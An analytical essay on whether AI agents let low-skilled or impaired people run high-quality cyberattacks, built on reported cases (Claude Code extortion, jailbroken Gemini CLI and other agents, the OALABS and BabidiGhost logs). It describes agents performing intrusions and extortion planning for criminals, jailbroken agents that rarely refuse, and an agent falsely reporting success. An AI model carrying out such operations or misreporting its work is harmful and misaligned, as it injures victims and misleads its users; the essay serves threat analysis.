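# AI Scaffolding, Attacker Skill and Attack Quality, and What Their Separation Means for Deterrence

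## Attacker skill and attack quality: what each means and why they were linked

In computer security, skill describes the person behind an attack, while quality describes the attack itself. For decades the two were so closely linked that investigators and network defenders estimated skill from quality. They took a patient, damaging intrusion as a sign of trained people with time and money. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that carry out long technical tasks on their own have weakened that inference, because a person with little training can now direct a coherent operation. How far skill and quality have separated is disputed, and the answer affects how police identify attackers, how governments try to deter them, and which attackers a hospital or power company prepares for.

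### The basic terms

The operator is the human who directs an attack, whoever or whatever carries out the steps. An operator's competence is what that person can do unaided, and it covers knowledge, planning, execution, troubleshooting, judgement and hiding their identity. People are rarely equally good at all of these. For example, someone may write excellent malware and then brag about it under a traceable name. A novice has no training or experience in the task, whatever their general education, so a history professor can be a novice at breaking into networks. A capable attacker can become an impaired operator, with less attention, memory or judgement than usual, because of alcohol, drugs, exhaustion, illness or a crisis.

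Attack quality is how well an operation works as a whole: whether its steps fit together, whether it achieves its aim, and how much harm it does. Sophistication, by contrast, is a rating that an analyst gives to an attack or an attacker, usually based on the tools and techniques used. *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*, a research paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives several reasons to distrust the word. Breached companies would rather describe a brilliant enemy than admit to poor security. An insurance claim looks better when the loss seems beyond the victim's control, and security firms attract attention by describing frightening adversaries. According to the paper, people also too often call an operation sophisticated simply because it worked.

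Scaffolding is the code, tools, stored instructions and memory added to an AI model so that it can carry out many steps in sequence. It turns a language model, which alone produces text, into an agent that can run a program, read the result and choose the next step. A playbook is a written procedure that a person or an AI agent can follow to repeat an operation.

### Crude experts and successful amateurs

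The 2015 breaches of TalkTalk, a British telecommunications company, show how loosely attacker skill and attack quality can be linked. TalkTalk called one of them "sophisticated and coordinated". Police investigating the breaches arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. In at least one breach, the attackers got in using a method that was many years old and that basic precautions would have blocked.

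The other case is the Equation group, which the security company Kaspersky Lab exposed in 2015 and which was probably a division of the US National Security Agency. Its hackers could hide malicious code so deep in a hard drive that it survived a complete wipe. Researchers believe they used that capability just five times. As the Belfer Center paper explains, capable attackers have good reasons to use the simplest tool that will do the job. Public tools cost less, complicate the investigation, and let attackers keep their best tools secret, so an expert may run a crude attack on purpose.

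A very good attack used to be decent evidence that the attacker had a minimum level of skill, and AI threatens that inference. A crude attack never proved that the attacker was unskilled, so AI changes less in that case.

### Why quality was evidence of skill

Good attacks used to require skilled people. The Belfer Center paper borrows a framework from David Aitel, a former NSA operator, for grading an operation by the source of its tools, how the attackers use them, communications, testing, persistence inside the target, and operational security (the habits that help an operator avoid identification). Doing better on each takes more money, time or training. The paper adds speed, scope and mistakes to these criteria. In a 2014 attack on the Sands casino company, for instance, intruders wiped many computers but understood the network so poorly that the damage spread less than it might have,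 and an investigator could infer the limits of their skill from that result.

Organisation mattered as well as individual talent. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that attack and defence both get easier as an organisation gets better at managing complex technology. If serious attacks need trained people and working teams, a shortage of them creates the skill bottleneck, a limit on how many attacks happen or how severe they are.

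Inferring an attacker's skill from the quality of an attack relies on likelihoods, and invented figures show how fragile the inference is. Suppose there are 100 novices for every expert, and that half of experts' attempts produce a high-quality attack, compared with one in 10,000 of novices' attempts. If everyone tries equally often, experts produce 50 high-quality attacks for every one by a novice. If a tool then raises the novices' rate to one in 100, experts are still 50 times more likely to succeed per attempt, but novices produce two high-quality attacks for every one by an expert. The inference can therefore fail before novices catch up with experts, as long as there are many novices and they occasionally succeed.

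### Ready-made tools before AI agents

This began long before AI agents. By 2000 security professionals scornfully called attackers who ran other people's programs "script kiddies". The Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy* (2000) describes attackers who chose a known weakness and searched the whole internet for vulnerable machines. Some understood nothing beyond typing "go". Most of their tools had one purpose and few options.

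*Tracking and Tracing Cyber-Attacks* (Lipson, 2002) charts the trend from 1980 to 2000, showing attacks becoming more sophisticated as the average intruder's knowledge declined. Howard Lipson, who worked at the CERT Coordination Center, which handled internet security incidents, attributed this to toolkits that skilled attackers built for novices. The chart's vertical axis runs only from "low" to "high", so it reflects expert opinion rather than measurements. Still, the idea that skill and quality were separating is at least 24 years old.

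Exploit kits turned the practice into a business. The kits, on the market since at least 2006, attacked the browsers of people who visited a malicious web page. Grier, Ballard and colleagues (2012), in *Manufacturing Compromise*, examined 77,000 malicious web addresses and found that 29% of them used one kit, Blackhole. Customers could rent a ready Blackhole server for $50 for an hour or up to $500 for a month. The kit checked each visitor's browser and picked an attack to match. Screenshots of its control panel suggested that it succeeded against 9 to 14% of visitors. Customers still had to lure the victims and decide what to install on their machines, though they could pay other sellers to do the luring.

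Criminals later began renting out ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Under "ransomware as a service", one group maintains the software while affiliates carry out the break-ins and share the proceeds. *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, describes how one such group, LockBit, attracted affiliates partly with a point-and-click panel that people with less technical skill could use. The FBI counted about 1,700 LockBit attacks in the United States from 2020, and victims there paid roughly $91 million.

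Microsoft (2022) wrote that the impact of a successful ransomware attack "remains the same regardless of the attacker's skills". This claim covers only attacks that succeed. In the same article, Microsoft stressed that human attackers made decisions at every stage based on what they found in the victim's network, and that they changed or replaced any tool a defence blocked. In a sample of 2,500 potential targets, 60 encountered activity linked to known ransomware attackers, who got into 20 of them and completed a ransomware attack on one.

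The criminal market rewarded skill in carrying out attacks. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, reported that many criminals were not expert at conducting attacks and that some could not use the available tools effectively. Ransomware code was cheap, with one program's source code on offer for as little as $2,000. Buyers of such code tended to be small, less skilled groups that were less likely to extract large sums from big companies. Affiliates who could break in and work through a network kept the larger share of the ransom, partly because of their skill.

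Gangs also tried to write the skill down. In 2021 an affiliate leaked the Conti gang's training manuals, according to The Record's *Disgruntled ransomware affiliate leaks the Conti gang's technical manuals* (2021). The manuals covered an attack from moving through a company's network to stealing and encrypting its files. Researchers at the security firm Cisco Talos translated them. SoS-VO's summary of that work, *Conti Ransomware Gang's Playbook Gets Translated Into English, Gives Insight Into Attacks*, describes methods meant to let low-skilled people attack valuable targets.

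All these products left the operator to adapt the attack to the target, find faults and join the stages together. A scanning tool checked for one weakness and moved on if it was absent. An exploit kit had a fixed stock of attacks. LockBit's panel was useful only to someone who had a way into a network. A manual could set out the stages in order, but the operator had to notice when one failed, work out why, and change the next. People still had to do this work, and they needed competence or the money and contacts to hire it.

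Some groups succeeded with little skill by choosing methods that required little. In *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, published in Communications of the ACM, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig called Lapsus$ and Killnet successful script kiddies. They relied on deceiving people and flooding websites with traffic.

### Skill and ability

In his July 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes skill from ability. Skill is what a person has learned to do, which corresponds to competence as defined above. Ability is what the person can accomplish with the available tools. Schneier argues that the two were the same for most of human history. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Some of that may have been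 bravado, but what they could actually do depended on their skill. Script kiddies had ability with hardly any skill, and AI is widening the gap faster than earlier tools did. Schneier notes that skill still matters, since AI systems do better in the hands of skilled attackers.

Schneier also argues that murderous doctors are rare, even though any doctor knows how to poison someone, because their long training instils a moral code along with the knowledge. Selection may be another reason, since someone impulsive or openly dangerous is unlikely to last through ten years of training. A person who acquires the ability without the training has been neither taught the code nor screened in this way.

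### Anthropic's claim of August 2025

The boldest version of the claim appears in the *Threat Intelligence Report* published in August 2025 by Anthropic, whose AI model Claude had been misused by criminals. In it, Anthropic argues that investigators can no longer infer "actor sophistication" from how complex an attack is, because AI gives anyone expertise on demand. Attack complexity is different from attack quality, since a complex attack can fail. "Actor sophistication" is an analyst's rating, which Anthropic's staff based largely on what people had asked Claude to do.

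The sentence ends an account of one criminal's extortion campaign, carried out using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In about a month, the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, rather than locking it. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 and were occasionally higher. Claude did much of the hands-on work and also made decisions that criminals normally make themselves, such as which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. Anthropic concluded that a single operator could now have the impact of an entire criminal team.

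There is little evidence in this case that the operator was a novice. The operator had given Claude Code a standing file of preferred methods and target priorities, and somebody with preferred methods has probably done or studied this kind of work before. The campaign is good evidence that AI can replace the labour of a team, but it does not show how much the operator could have done alone. It is also unclear how much money the extortion made, since Anthropic reported demands but no payments.

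Anthropic's phrase about people with "few technical skills" fits two other cases better. In one, a ransomware seller based in Britain charged $400 to $1,200 for packages and seemed unable to build or repair the complicated parts without Claude. In the other, North Korean workers held remote programming jobs at Western companies under false identities. This was employment fraud rather than a network attack, but it shows the bottleneck clearly. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which probably limited how many it could deploy, and Anthropic judged that AI had removed that limit.

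Anthropic inferred the lack of skill in both cases from requests for help, but people also ask for help with things they could do themselves. The inference looks safe for the North Korean workers, because Anthropic's simulated examples of their questions include how to use Outlook. But the same report describes a Chinese group, expert in databases and several operating systems, that used Claude against Vietnamese targets for nine months. An investigator can therefore infer little about an attacker's skill from the fact that they used Claude.

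### Three claims that need different evidence

People often conflate three claims about AI and attackers: that more people can attack, that each attack is better, and that attackers are harder to stop. Any of these can be true without the others.

The claim that AI lets more people attack is about uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with AI than a similar person achieves without it. The evidence would be novices who succeed with AI at tasks that similar novices fail at without it. Script kiddies enlarged the pool of attackers in the same way, but their attacks stayed mediocre.

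Attacks can get better without any new attackers, because AI helps experts too. Average attack quality can hide this improvement, since the typical attack may get worse if many novices start attacking, even when every operator improves. A fair test compares operators of similar skill, with and without AI.

Whether attackers are harder to stop depends as much on the defenders as on the attackers. Deterrence by punishment discourages attacks by making attackers expect consequences if they are caught. It relies on attribution, which means establishing who is responsible, from the type of actor down to a named person. Lipson considered tracing attackers central to deterrence for that reason, and Guitton and Korzak (2013) had already warned in *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution* that an attack's sophistication may not be enough to determine its origin. Deterrence by denial discourages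 an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, and defenders had better prospects with it. According to the NCSC paper, basic measures such as prompt software updates and a second login check would have interrupted most ransomware attacks. Which of these measures a defender chooses depends on a threat model, an account of who might attack, with what ability, and what needs protection. Many threat models rank attackers in tiers of sophistication.

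A larger pool of attackers might change nothing for a defender if they all use the same tool because, as an anonymous commenter on Schneier's essay pointed out, a defence that stops one script kiddie stops them all. That argument is much less reassuring when each attacker has an agent that can try something else after the first attempt fails.

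## Which parts of competence scaffolding replaces

An agent that can try again after a failed attempt does troubleshooting that toolkits and manuals left to people, but that is only one part of competence. Agents replace some parts much better than others. The assessments below apply to scaffolded agents as of 2026, and a chatbot that only answers questions replaces much less.

| Part of competence | What it involves | Who supplies it when an operator uses an agent |
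|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowing the methods, tools and systems | The agent, for established methods |
| Planning | Turning an aim into ordered steps | Mostly the agent |
| Execution | Writing code and running commands | The agent |
| Fault-finding | Noticing that a step failed, finding the cause and fixing it | Partly the agent, which does best with faults it can observe and test |
| Continuity over time | Remembering past steps and knowing the next one | Partly the agent, if the scaffolding saves its progress |
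| Choice of aims | Deciding whom to attack and what to gain | The operator, though agents make suggestions |
| Judgement of results | Telling whether the work is right and worth having | Mostly the operator |
| Operational security | Avoiding identification | Mostly the operator |

### Knowledge, planning and execution

In early 2026, one attacker, or possibly a small group, with low-to-medium technical ability broke into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), commercial AI services wrote much of the code and the attack plans, including time estimates and expected success rates. The plans' commands were technically accurate, but when a target differed from the plan, the attacker could not work out what had gone wrong or find another way in, and moved on to an easier victim. AI supplied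 the knowledge and planning but left most of the troubleshooting to the attacker.

An agent closes more of that gap when its scaffolding lets it see the results of its commands. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes data thieves who gave an agent a general goal, such as making use of a stolen login. The agent examined the victim's systems, wrote and ran programs, and repeated these steps until it finished. According to Anthropic, the thieves often had little direct understanding of the systems they stole from.

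Google's threat researchers found a similar case, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). An attacker combined a coding chatbot with prepared playbooks and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The troubleshooting ran without an operator. But Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets.

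*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) looked for the same pattern in 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The operator's technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. One espionage group scored the maximum of 100 while using about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in its scaffolding, which let Claude link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next.

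The score measures how worrying the misuse was, not whether an attack succeeded, so it is weak evidence about what novices can achieve. Most of the accounts also used Claude mainly to prepare attacks, and only 54 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

### The bandcampro logs

A Russian-speaking criminal known as bandcampro left a much more detailed record of how he and his AI agent divided the work. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, which the research arm of the security company Trend Micro published in July 2026, analyses about 200 of his sessions with Gemini CLI, a Google AI agent. The logs run from 19 March to 21 April 2026. Bandcampro controlled eight infected computers at a dental clinic and had access to its database, all by typing requests in plain Russian. When he asked which machines were online, for instance, the agent queried the server and reported back.

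He wrote 11% of the text in the logs. TrendAI credits the AI with 80% of the design work, all the coding and command execution, and 90% of the fault-finding. The share of text means little on its own, since language models produce a lot of text and one short instruction can start an hour of work. The other percentages are more informative, but they are estimates, and TrendAI does not explain how it made them.

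TrendAI thinks an experienced developer could have written the code within a day, and it contained no techniques for evading security software. This fits poorly with TrendAI's claim that such an operation used to require someone with years of specialised experience. The agent probably saved bandcampro the cost of hiring an ordinary programmer rather than an elite one.

He seems to have had little ability of his own. He once asked the AI for a program that would spread by itself from machine to machine, and it refused. According to TrendAI, when the AI kept refusing a request, he gave up and asked for something else.

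### How long the "six-minute" migration took

TrendAI's headline finding is that bandcampro moved his operation to a new server in six minutes. Security software had begun to block his old setup, so he told the agent to study the migration guide and let it carry out the move.

In TrendAI's own timeline, the move to the new server went less smoothly. Bandcampro gave the instruction at 12:42, and the new server was running by 12:48. The agent then announced "VICTORY!", according to TrendAI's companion report from May 2026, *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*. When bandcampro came back from a break at 14:20, the agent reported that no infected machines had connected. At 15:12 it found that traffic was still going to both the old server and the new one, and it told him to shut down the old one. He did, and at 15:22 the agent confirmed that every machine was back.

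The migration really took two hours and 40 minutes, because a server with no machines connected to it controls nothing. About an hour and a half of that passed before anyone is known to have noticed the problem. Diagnosing it took another 52 minutes. TrendAI's figure of "merely 10 minutes" for the later debugging covers only the time from diagnosis to repair.

The six-minute figure also excludes the preparation. Before the six minutes began, the AI had condensed the old set-up into a two-page file, and the migration guide already existed. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reported more carefully that the "initial migration" took six minutes.

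TrendAI's July report says bandcampro did none of the debugging, while its May report says he and Gemini "debugged together". In both accounts the agent appears to have done most of the diagnosis, and his clearest contribution was switching off a server when told to. Two hours and 40 minutes is still quick for someone who apparently could not have done the job alone. The correction therefore weakens the claim about speed more than the claim that the agent replaced technical competence.

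### Aims, judgement and operational security

Bandcampro decided the operation's purpose, though TrendAI counted 59 unprompted suggestions or improvements from the agent in the migration session alone. People still mostly make the larger decisions. Anthropic found that they were still heavily involved in picking targets, making money from the results and reviewing the agents' work.

A Chinese-backed group tried to break into about 30 companies in 2025. AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six decision points in each attempt, according to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*. AI did a close to equal share of bandcampro's work, but he was a lone fraudster with eight infected computers. The percentage of work an agent does is evidently a poor guide to how serious an operation is, and the human contribution may explain some of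 the difference.

TrendAI calls Bandcampro low-skilled, but that describes only his technical ability. He had run a Telegram channel aimed at American conspiracy theorists, with about 17,000 subscribers, since February 2021, and began using AI for it only in September 2025. In the channel's first two years, most of its posts came from other channels that promoted cryptocurrency fraud, so he had years of practice at gathering an audience and steering it towards scams. Someone new to fraud might have got less out of the same agent, which would fit the finding in Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* that existing skill largely determines what attackers achieve with AI.

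Even with that experience, his results were modest. According to the May report, he cracked 29 website administrator accounts, got into at least one company and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallet. His scheme to promote a new token collapsed before it made much money, and the chatbot he had built to draw in victims was broken when the researchers examined it. The evidence supports the claim that the agent gave bandcampro a working technical operation, and that he made little money with it. It does not support the July report's broader conclusion that criminal success no longer depends on skill and experience, but on imagination and working well with AI.

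One night shows how much judgement the agent left to him. He set up a program to publish posts in the voice of an American veteran, then went to bed, probably for nine hours. When he came back, he found that it had posted every 20 minutes all night, with Russian slang in the English text, and so had been giving him away for hours. He needed no programming knowledge to spot the problem, only a sense of how a real American veteran would behave. Gemini fixed the schedule once he complained.

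Agents can help an operator hide. Bandcampro's agent set up an anonymous proxy for him, and some propagandists in Anthropic's report had Claude help remove metadata and codenames from their material. But bandcampro left his entire working environment exposed online, which is how TrendAI came to study him. The firewall attacker kept plans and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. The logs of a third attacker, who broke into 14 organisations with agents' help, revealed his identity and location, according to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*.

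Such operators are probably less careless on average than these cases suggest, because researchers mostly see the files of people who fail to protect them. Still, the cases show that an agent can run a competent operation and still fail to hide its owner.

### Playbooks as portable know-how

Bandcampro gave the agent a collection of stolen passwords, and it worked out which company the victim had access to and found an internal administration page. Then the session outgrew the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, and the model lost track of what it was doing. TrendAI says this was the only reason the intrusion failed. A competent attacker might have continued the intrusion from there, but bandcampro evidently did not.

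Files solve part of this problem because they outlast the session. The know-how for bandcampro's server operation fitted into three text files totaling about 5 KB, or four printed pages. The first held standing instructions for the agent. The second was a playbook for running the operation and dealing with common faults, and the third gave six steps for restoring everything on a new server. The agent could read them in a new session and carry on. Bandcampro also had the agent keep a list of the tools it had set up for him.

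A Chinese-speaking espionage group described in Anthropic's report saved target lists, stolen credentials and the state of each operation between sessions, so that an agent could resume in the middle of a campaign. Some of the group's collection and research continued while the operators were away.

A playbook also passes know-how from one person to another. Readers of the Conti gang's manuals had to carry out each step themselves and cope when one failed, whereas an agent can do much of both from the same few pages. TrendAI predicts that criminals will share such files on forums, with no technical handover. Propagandists in Anthropic's report already reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, and one was building a course to teach the method.

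How much a playbook helps depends on who wrote it and how. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested agents on tasks in a range of fields, with and without "skills", which are instruction files much like playbooks. Files that people prepared raised the success rate by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points. Files that agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points.

That result may not apply to bandcampro's files, although AI wrote at least one of them. The agents in the benchmark wrote instructions for tasks they had not attempted, while his agent was summarising a system that already worked. Automatic methods have also improved. On the same benchmark, *Skill∞* (2026) repeatedly refined its files and reached a success rate of 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for files prepared by people and 45.5% for no files.

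The files help less when nobody has picked the right one for the agent. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents had to search a collection of 34,000 skills themselves, and their performance dropped substantially. When the collection lacked the files written for the task, agents did little better than with no files. A novice with downloaded files would therefore still need one that matched the target, or an agent good enough to manage without it.

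### Why stored instructions could carry an impaired operator

Files might help an impaired operator even more than a novice. This is an inference from how scaffolding works, and nothing in TrendAI's reports suggests that bandcampro was impaired.

In a long operation, the operator normally has to remember the plan, track which steps are finished, notice errors and stay on task for hours. Impairment weakens these abilities. With scaffolding, one file holds the plan and another records progress, and the agent can read both at the start of every session. An operator who loses track of the plan or falls asleep can pick up the operation where they left it. They only have to supply a short statement of what they want. Bandcampro started his migration with one sentence and was away from the keyboard for part of what followed.

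The argument works for planning, execution and continuity, because the files and the agent keep track of what the operator would otherwise have to remember. It does not extend to choosing aims, judging results or staying hidden, and impairment could badly damage the operator's ability to do these. If the argument is right, an impaired operator with a good agent should produce technically coherent attacks with badly chosen targets and careless concealment.

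The files also have to be good before the impaired operator needs them. The operator could have prepared them when less impaired, or obtained them from someone else. If an agent marks a failed step as successful in its progress record, the next session starts from that error, and an impaired operator is unlikely to notice.

### Mistakes that nobody competent checks

But an operator who relies on an agent this heavily may be unable to catch its mistakes. Even people doing ordinary work find this hard. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes did the job correctly, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left hidden defects. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not expose the problem, or misread evidence of it.

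Better displays may not help people catch an agent's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found in user studies that people missed small but important errors in an agent's step-by-step record. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. According to the review *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), even experienced developers often treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. An untrained or impaired attacker would presumably do worse, because they would have less knowledge to check the work against.

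The agent's mistakes sometimes hurt the attacker. Bandcampro's new server was unusable for about two and a half hours after the agent had reported success, and Talos describes a bulk-email operation in which the AI spent much of its time fixing faults it had introduced itself. Mistakes could also hurt victims. An agent might attack the wrong organisation, or destroy records that an extortionist only meant to copy, and an operator who cannot read its commands would have little chance of stopping it in time.

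## Documented attacks by unskilled or impaired operators

Operators who could not have checked their agent's work have broken into many organisations. The best evidence about them comes from recovered session logs, which record what an operator typed and so often show what the operator did not know. In several cases from 2026, there is evidence of the operator's low skill that is independent of the quality of the attack. These cases provide convincing evidence about break-ins, weak evidence about profits, and almost none about impaired operators.

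### The OALABS logs

OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026, draws on evidence the researchers got by luck. An attacker had broken into a friend's server and was using it to launch further attacks. Before cleaning up, the friend copied the attacker's whole working directory. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had run on the server, so their full logs survived. The logs covered more than 1,000 sessions, and the researchers had Claude write a program to help sort through them.

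The attacker relied mainly on Claude and gave it very little instruction. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* gives "recon this" as an example of his prompts. Claude then looked for exposed services, identified weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, confirmed access and collected the data. It also wrote up each successful break-in, with a dollar estimate of what the data might sell for. The attacker got into at least 14 companies this way.

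OALABS inferred his lack of skill partly from these vague instructions. They are weak evidence on their own, since an expert who trusted the agent might type the same two words. He also had to ask how to make money from what he had stolen, which is stronger evidence because people who steal data for a living usually know beforehand how they will sell it. Claude eventually listed options that included extortion, selling the data and stealing funds directly, and it ranked his victims by likely value in a report titled "Goldmine". He also had Claude edit his CV, which included his full name, on the installation he was using for break-ins.

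"Low-skilled" describes him better than "novice", though. He had stolen the Claude installation from a software developer in February 2026, and his files included other stolen copies, so he seems to have done this repeatedly.

The logs contain no confirmation that he sold data, extorted anyone or stole money. He could have sold data through a messaging app without it appearing in the agents' logs, but he was still asking for ideas, so he had probably not sold much. The number of companies he attacked without success is also unclear, so the 14 successes can't be turned into a success rate. However, he was using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation behind the best models when OALABS wrote, and someone equally unskilled could presumably do more with a newer model.

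### Amazon's firewall attacker

The campaign against more than 600 firewalls, which AWS also studied through files left publicly accessible, ran for about five weeks in January and February 2026. The attacker got in through internet-facing login pages with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, without needing to exploit a flaw in the firewalls.

The attacker broke into six hundred firewalls, each a way into a network, but apparently got much further in only a small share of cases. In several organisations, the attacker took over the central system of user accounts and went after the backups, which ransomware gangs often do before they lock a victim's data. AWS described this as possible preparation for ransomware but did not report that any ransomware followed.

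The campaign mostly failed against well-defended targets. The attacker recorded in their notes that some organisations had installed the relevant updates or closed the connections the attack needed. An expert with hundreds of easier targets would also skip these, so giving up on them does not prove incompetence. The attacker's failures at troubleshooting are stronger grounds for AWS's low-to-medium rating, because how an operator responds when a plan fails is better evidence of competence than requests for help.

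### BabidiGhost

The most detailed case of an operator with obvious technical gaps dates from November 2026. The security company SOCRadar reconstructed it from a server whose home directory the operator had left open to the internet, and ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) summarises the findings. Over nine days the French-speaking operator, whom SOCRadar calls BabidiGhost, typed 1,801 plain-language orders to an agent that someone had altered so that it rarely refused. He could not find his own output files, and the agent wrote the scanning tools, the attack code and the programs that extracted the data.

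That last detail is the best evidence that he lacked skill. *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he wrote in misspelled French, but this is weak evidence because many good programmers spell badly. His orders are stronger evidence than his spelling. In one, he asked for 13 files of 1,000 full records each, with bank account numbers, "nice and tidy". He described the product he wanted and left the method entirely to the agent.

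He still gave the agent an average of 200 orders a day. The 1,801 orders led to 5,779 requests from the agent to its model, or about three per order. An agent that does all the technical work can evidently still need a lot of steering, at least from someone who does not know what to ask for.

The operator targeted more than 50 organisations and datasets, mainly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. SOCRadar examined 14 of them closely. The agent breached two, partly breached three, failed to breach four, and only carried out reconnaissance on the other five. Some of the losses were serious. An insurer lost its customer database through a dashboard it had not updated, and 13 town halls lost about 8.6 GB of archives through a storage system with a weak administrator password.

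Ordinary precautions stopped him elsewhere. The agent wrote 11 programs to guess one-time login codes, but all failed. It found 49 addresses belonging to banks but could reach none of them, because the banks accepted connections only from approved locations. Faisal's title, which refers to robbed banks, is therefore misleading.

The known scale of the attacks grew when SOCRadar examined a second server, the one the agent had been running on. Its *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) reports a total of 1,093 hijacked servers in four weeks, all running Metabase, a program for displaying company data. The agent had targeted 19,979 Metabase servers and hijacked about 5.5% of them. According to ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026), the agent also took control of videoconferencing equipment at a United Nations office in Kenya and the whole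 account system of a French local government body, and it delivered 7,647 fake tax-fine emails in Belgium. The recorded bill for the model was about $27.

The figure of 1,093 is the least novel part of the case, because script kiddies were already searching the internet in 2000 for machines with a single published flaw. The US government had listed one of the flaws as under active attack since August, and ready-made tests for it were circulating. The takeover of an entire account system is better evidence of what the agent added, because a single-purpose tool would have stopped at the first machine.

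Other people also supplied some of the skill BabidiGhost lacked. SOCRadar traced the agent to tools from BlackHatSect0r, a French-speaking hacking collective, and judged him to be the second operator using them and by far the less skilled. Like an exploit kit customer, he relied on other people's tools, but his were much more adaptable. SOCRadar thinks he intended to resell data and commit fraud, but it is unclear how much he earned, if anything.

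### Cases from Japan

Police investigations can establish a person's background, which logs cannot. In 2024 Tokyo police arrested an unemployed 25-year-old who had used several AI chatbots to write ransomware. He had no IT training and told investigators he had believed he could do anything by asking AI. He is closer to a true novice than any of the operators above. He also achieved less, since police knew of no victims. A court gave him a suspended prison sentence.

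In February 2025 police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of using stolen login details to take out phone contracts with Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese network, and reselling them. Police said the boys had used ChatGPT to help with the program that tried the logins, and had made about 7.5 million yen, roughly $50,000, in cryptocurrency. The boys had much weaker AI than BabidiGhost and no agent to run the operation, but they had a product with ready buyers, and the evidence that they made money is much clearer.

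Some teenage attackers are skilled. In December 2025 police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over an attack on the company behind Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafés, in which the personal data of about seven million customers may have leaked. He had used ChatGPT, but he had also taught himself to program from primary school onwards and had won a prize in a cybersecurity competition. His case shows AI helping a talented attacker.

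### Low-skill claims in Anthropic's September 2026 report

The same caution applies to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. One heading reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and Anthropic argues that state groups and smaller criminal groups now differ mainly in intent. Most of the report's cases support a narrower claim, that one person or a few people can now do the work of many.

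The closest match to this heading is a lone French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in spring 2026. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The stolen data included lists of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built a dark web service where users could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

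Anthropic presents this as AI turning a low-level hacktivist into the equal of a professional espionage group, but offers little evidence that the person started at a low level. The campaign relied on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and on a purpose-built tool for finding other people's AI access keys. Claude helped develop the attack on WordPress, but a good programmer might have asked for the same help to save time. The case is strong evidence of what one person can do, but weak evidence that an unskilled person could do the same.

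Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates, but they had technical training that novices lack. Both were studying at a school of computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Their group targeted about 50 organisations, and one of its automated research programs found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment in a single month.

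The data thieves who often did not understand the systems they were robbing are harder to classify. Anthropic links them to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for extortion, and describes this type of criminal as "advanced". In one case they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. An experienced thief may still be unfamiliar with a particular victim's database.

A case that did not involve hacking is a clearer example of AI supplying a missing skill. An operator working in Chinese, whom Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government, tried to recruit informants in Syria to report on Uyghur fighters in the Syrian army. The operator knew no Arabic. Claude drafted the recruitment messages in the local dialect, translated the replies, and played an Arabic-speaking expert to check whether the deception was believable. The operator was probably not new to intelligence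 work, however, and choosing people under financial or family pressure required no Arabic. Anthropic does not report whether anyone agreed to inform.

In Bangladesh, one person used a custom program and 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 false stories in support of a political party. That output looks like the work of a staffed newsroom. Anthropic found matching videos on several social media channels, but no evidence that they reached a wider audience.

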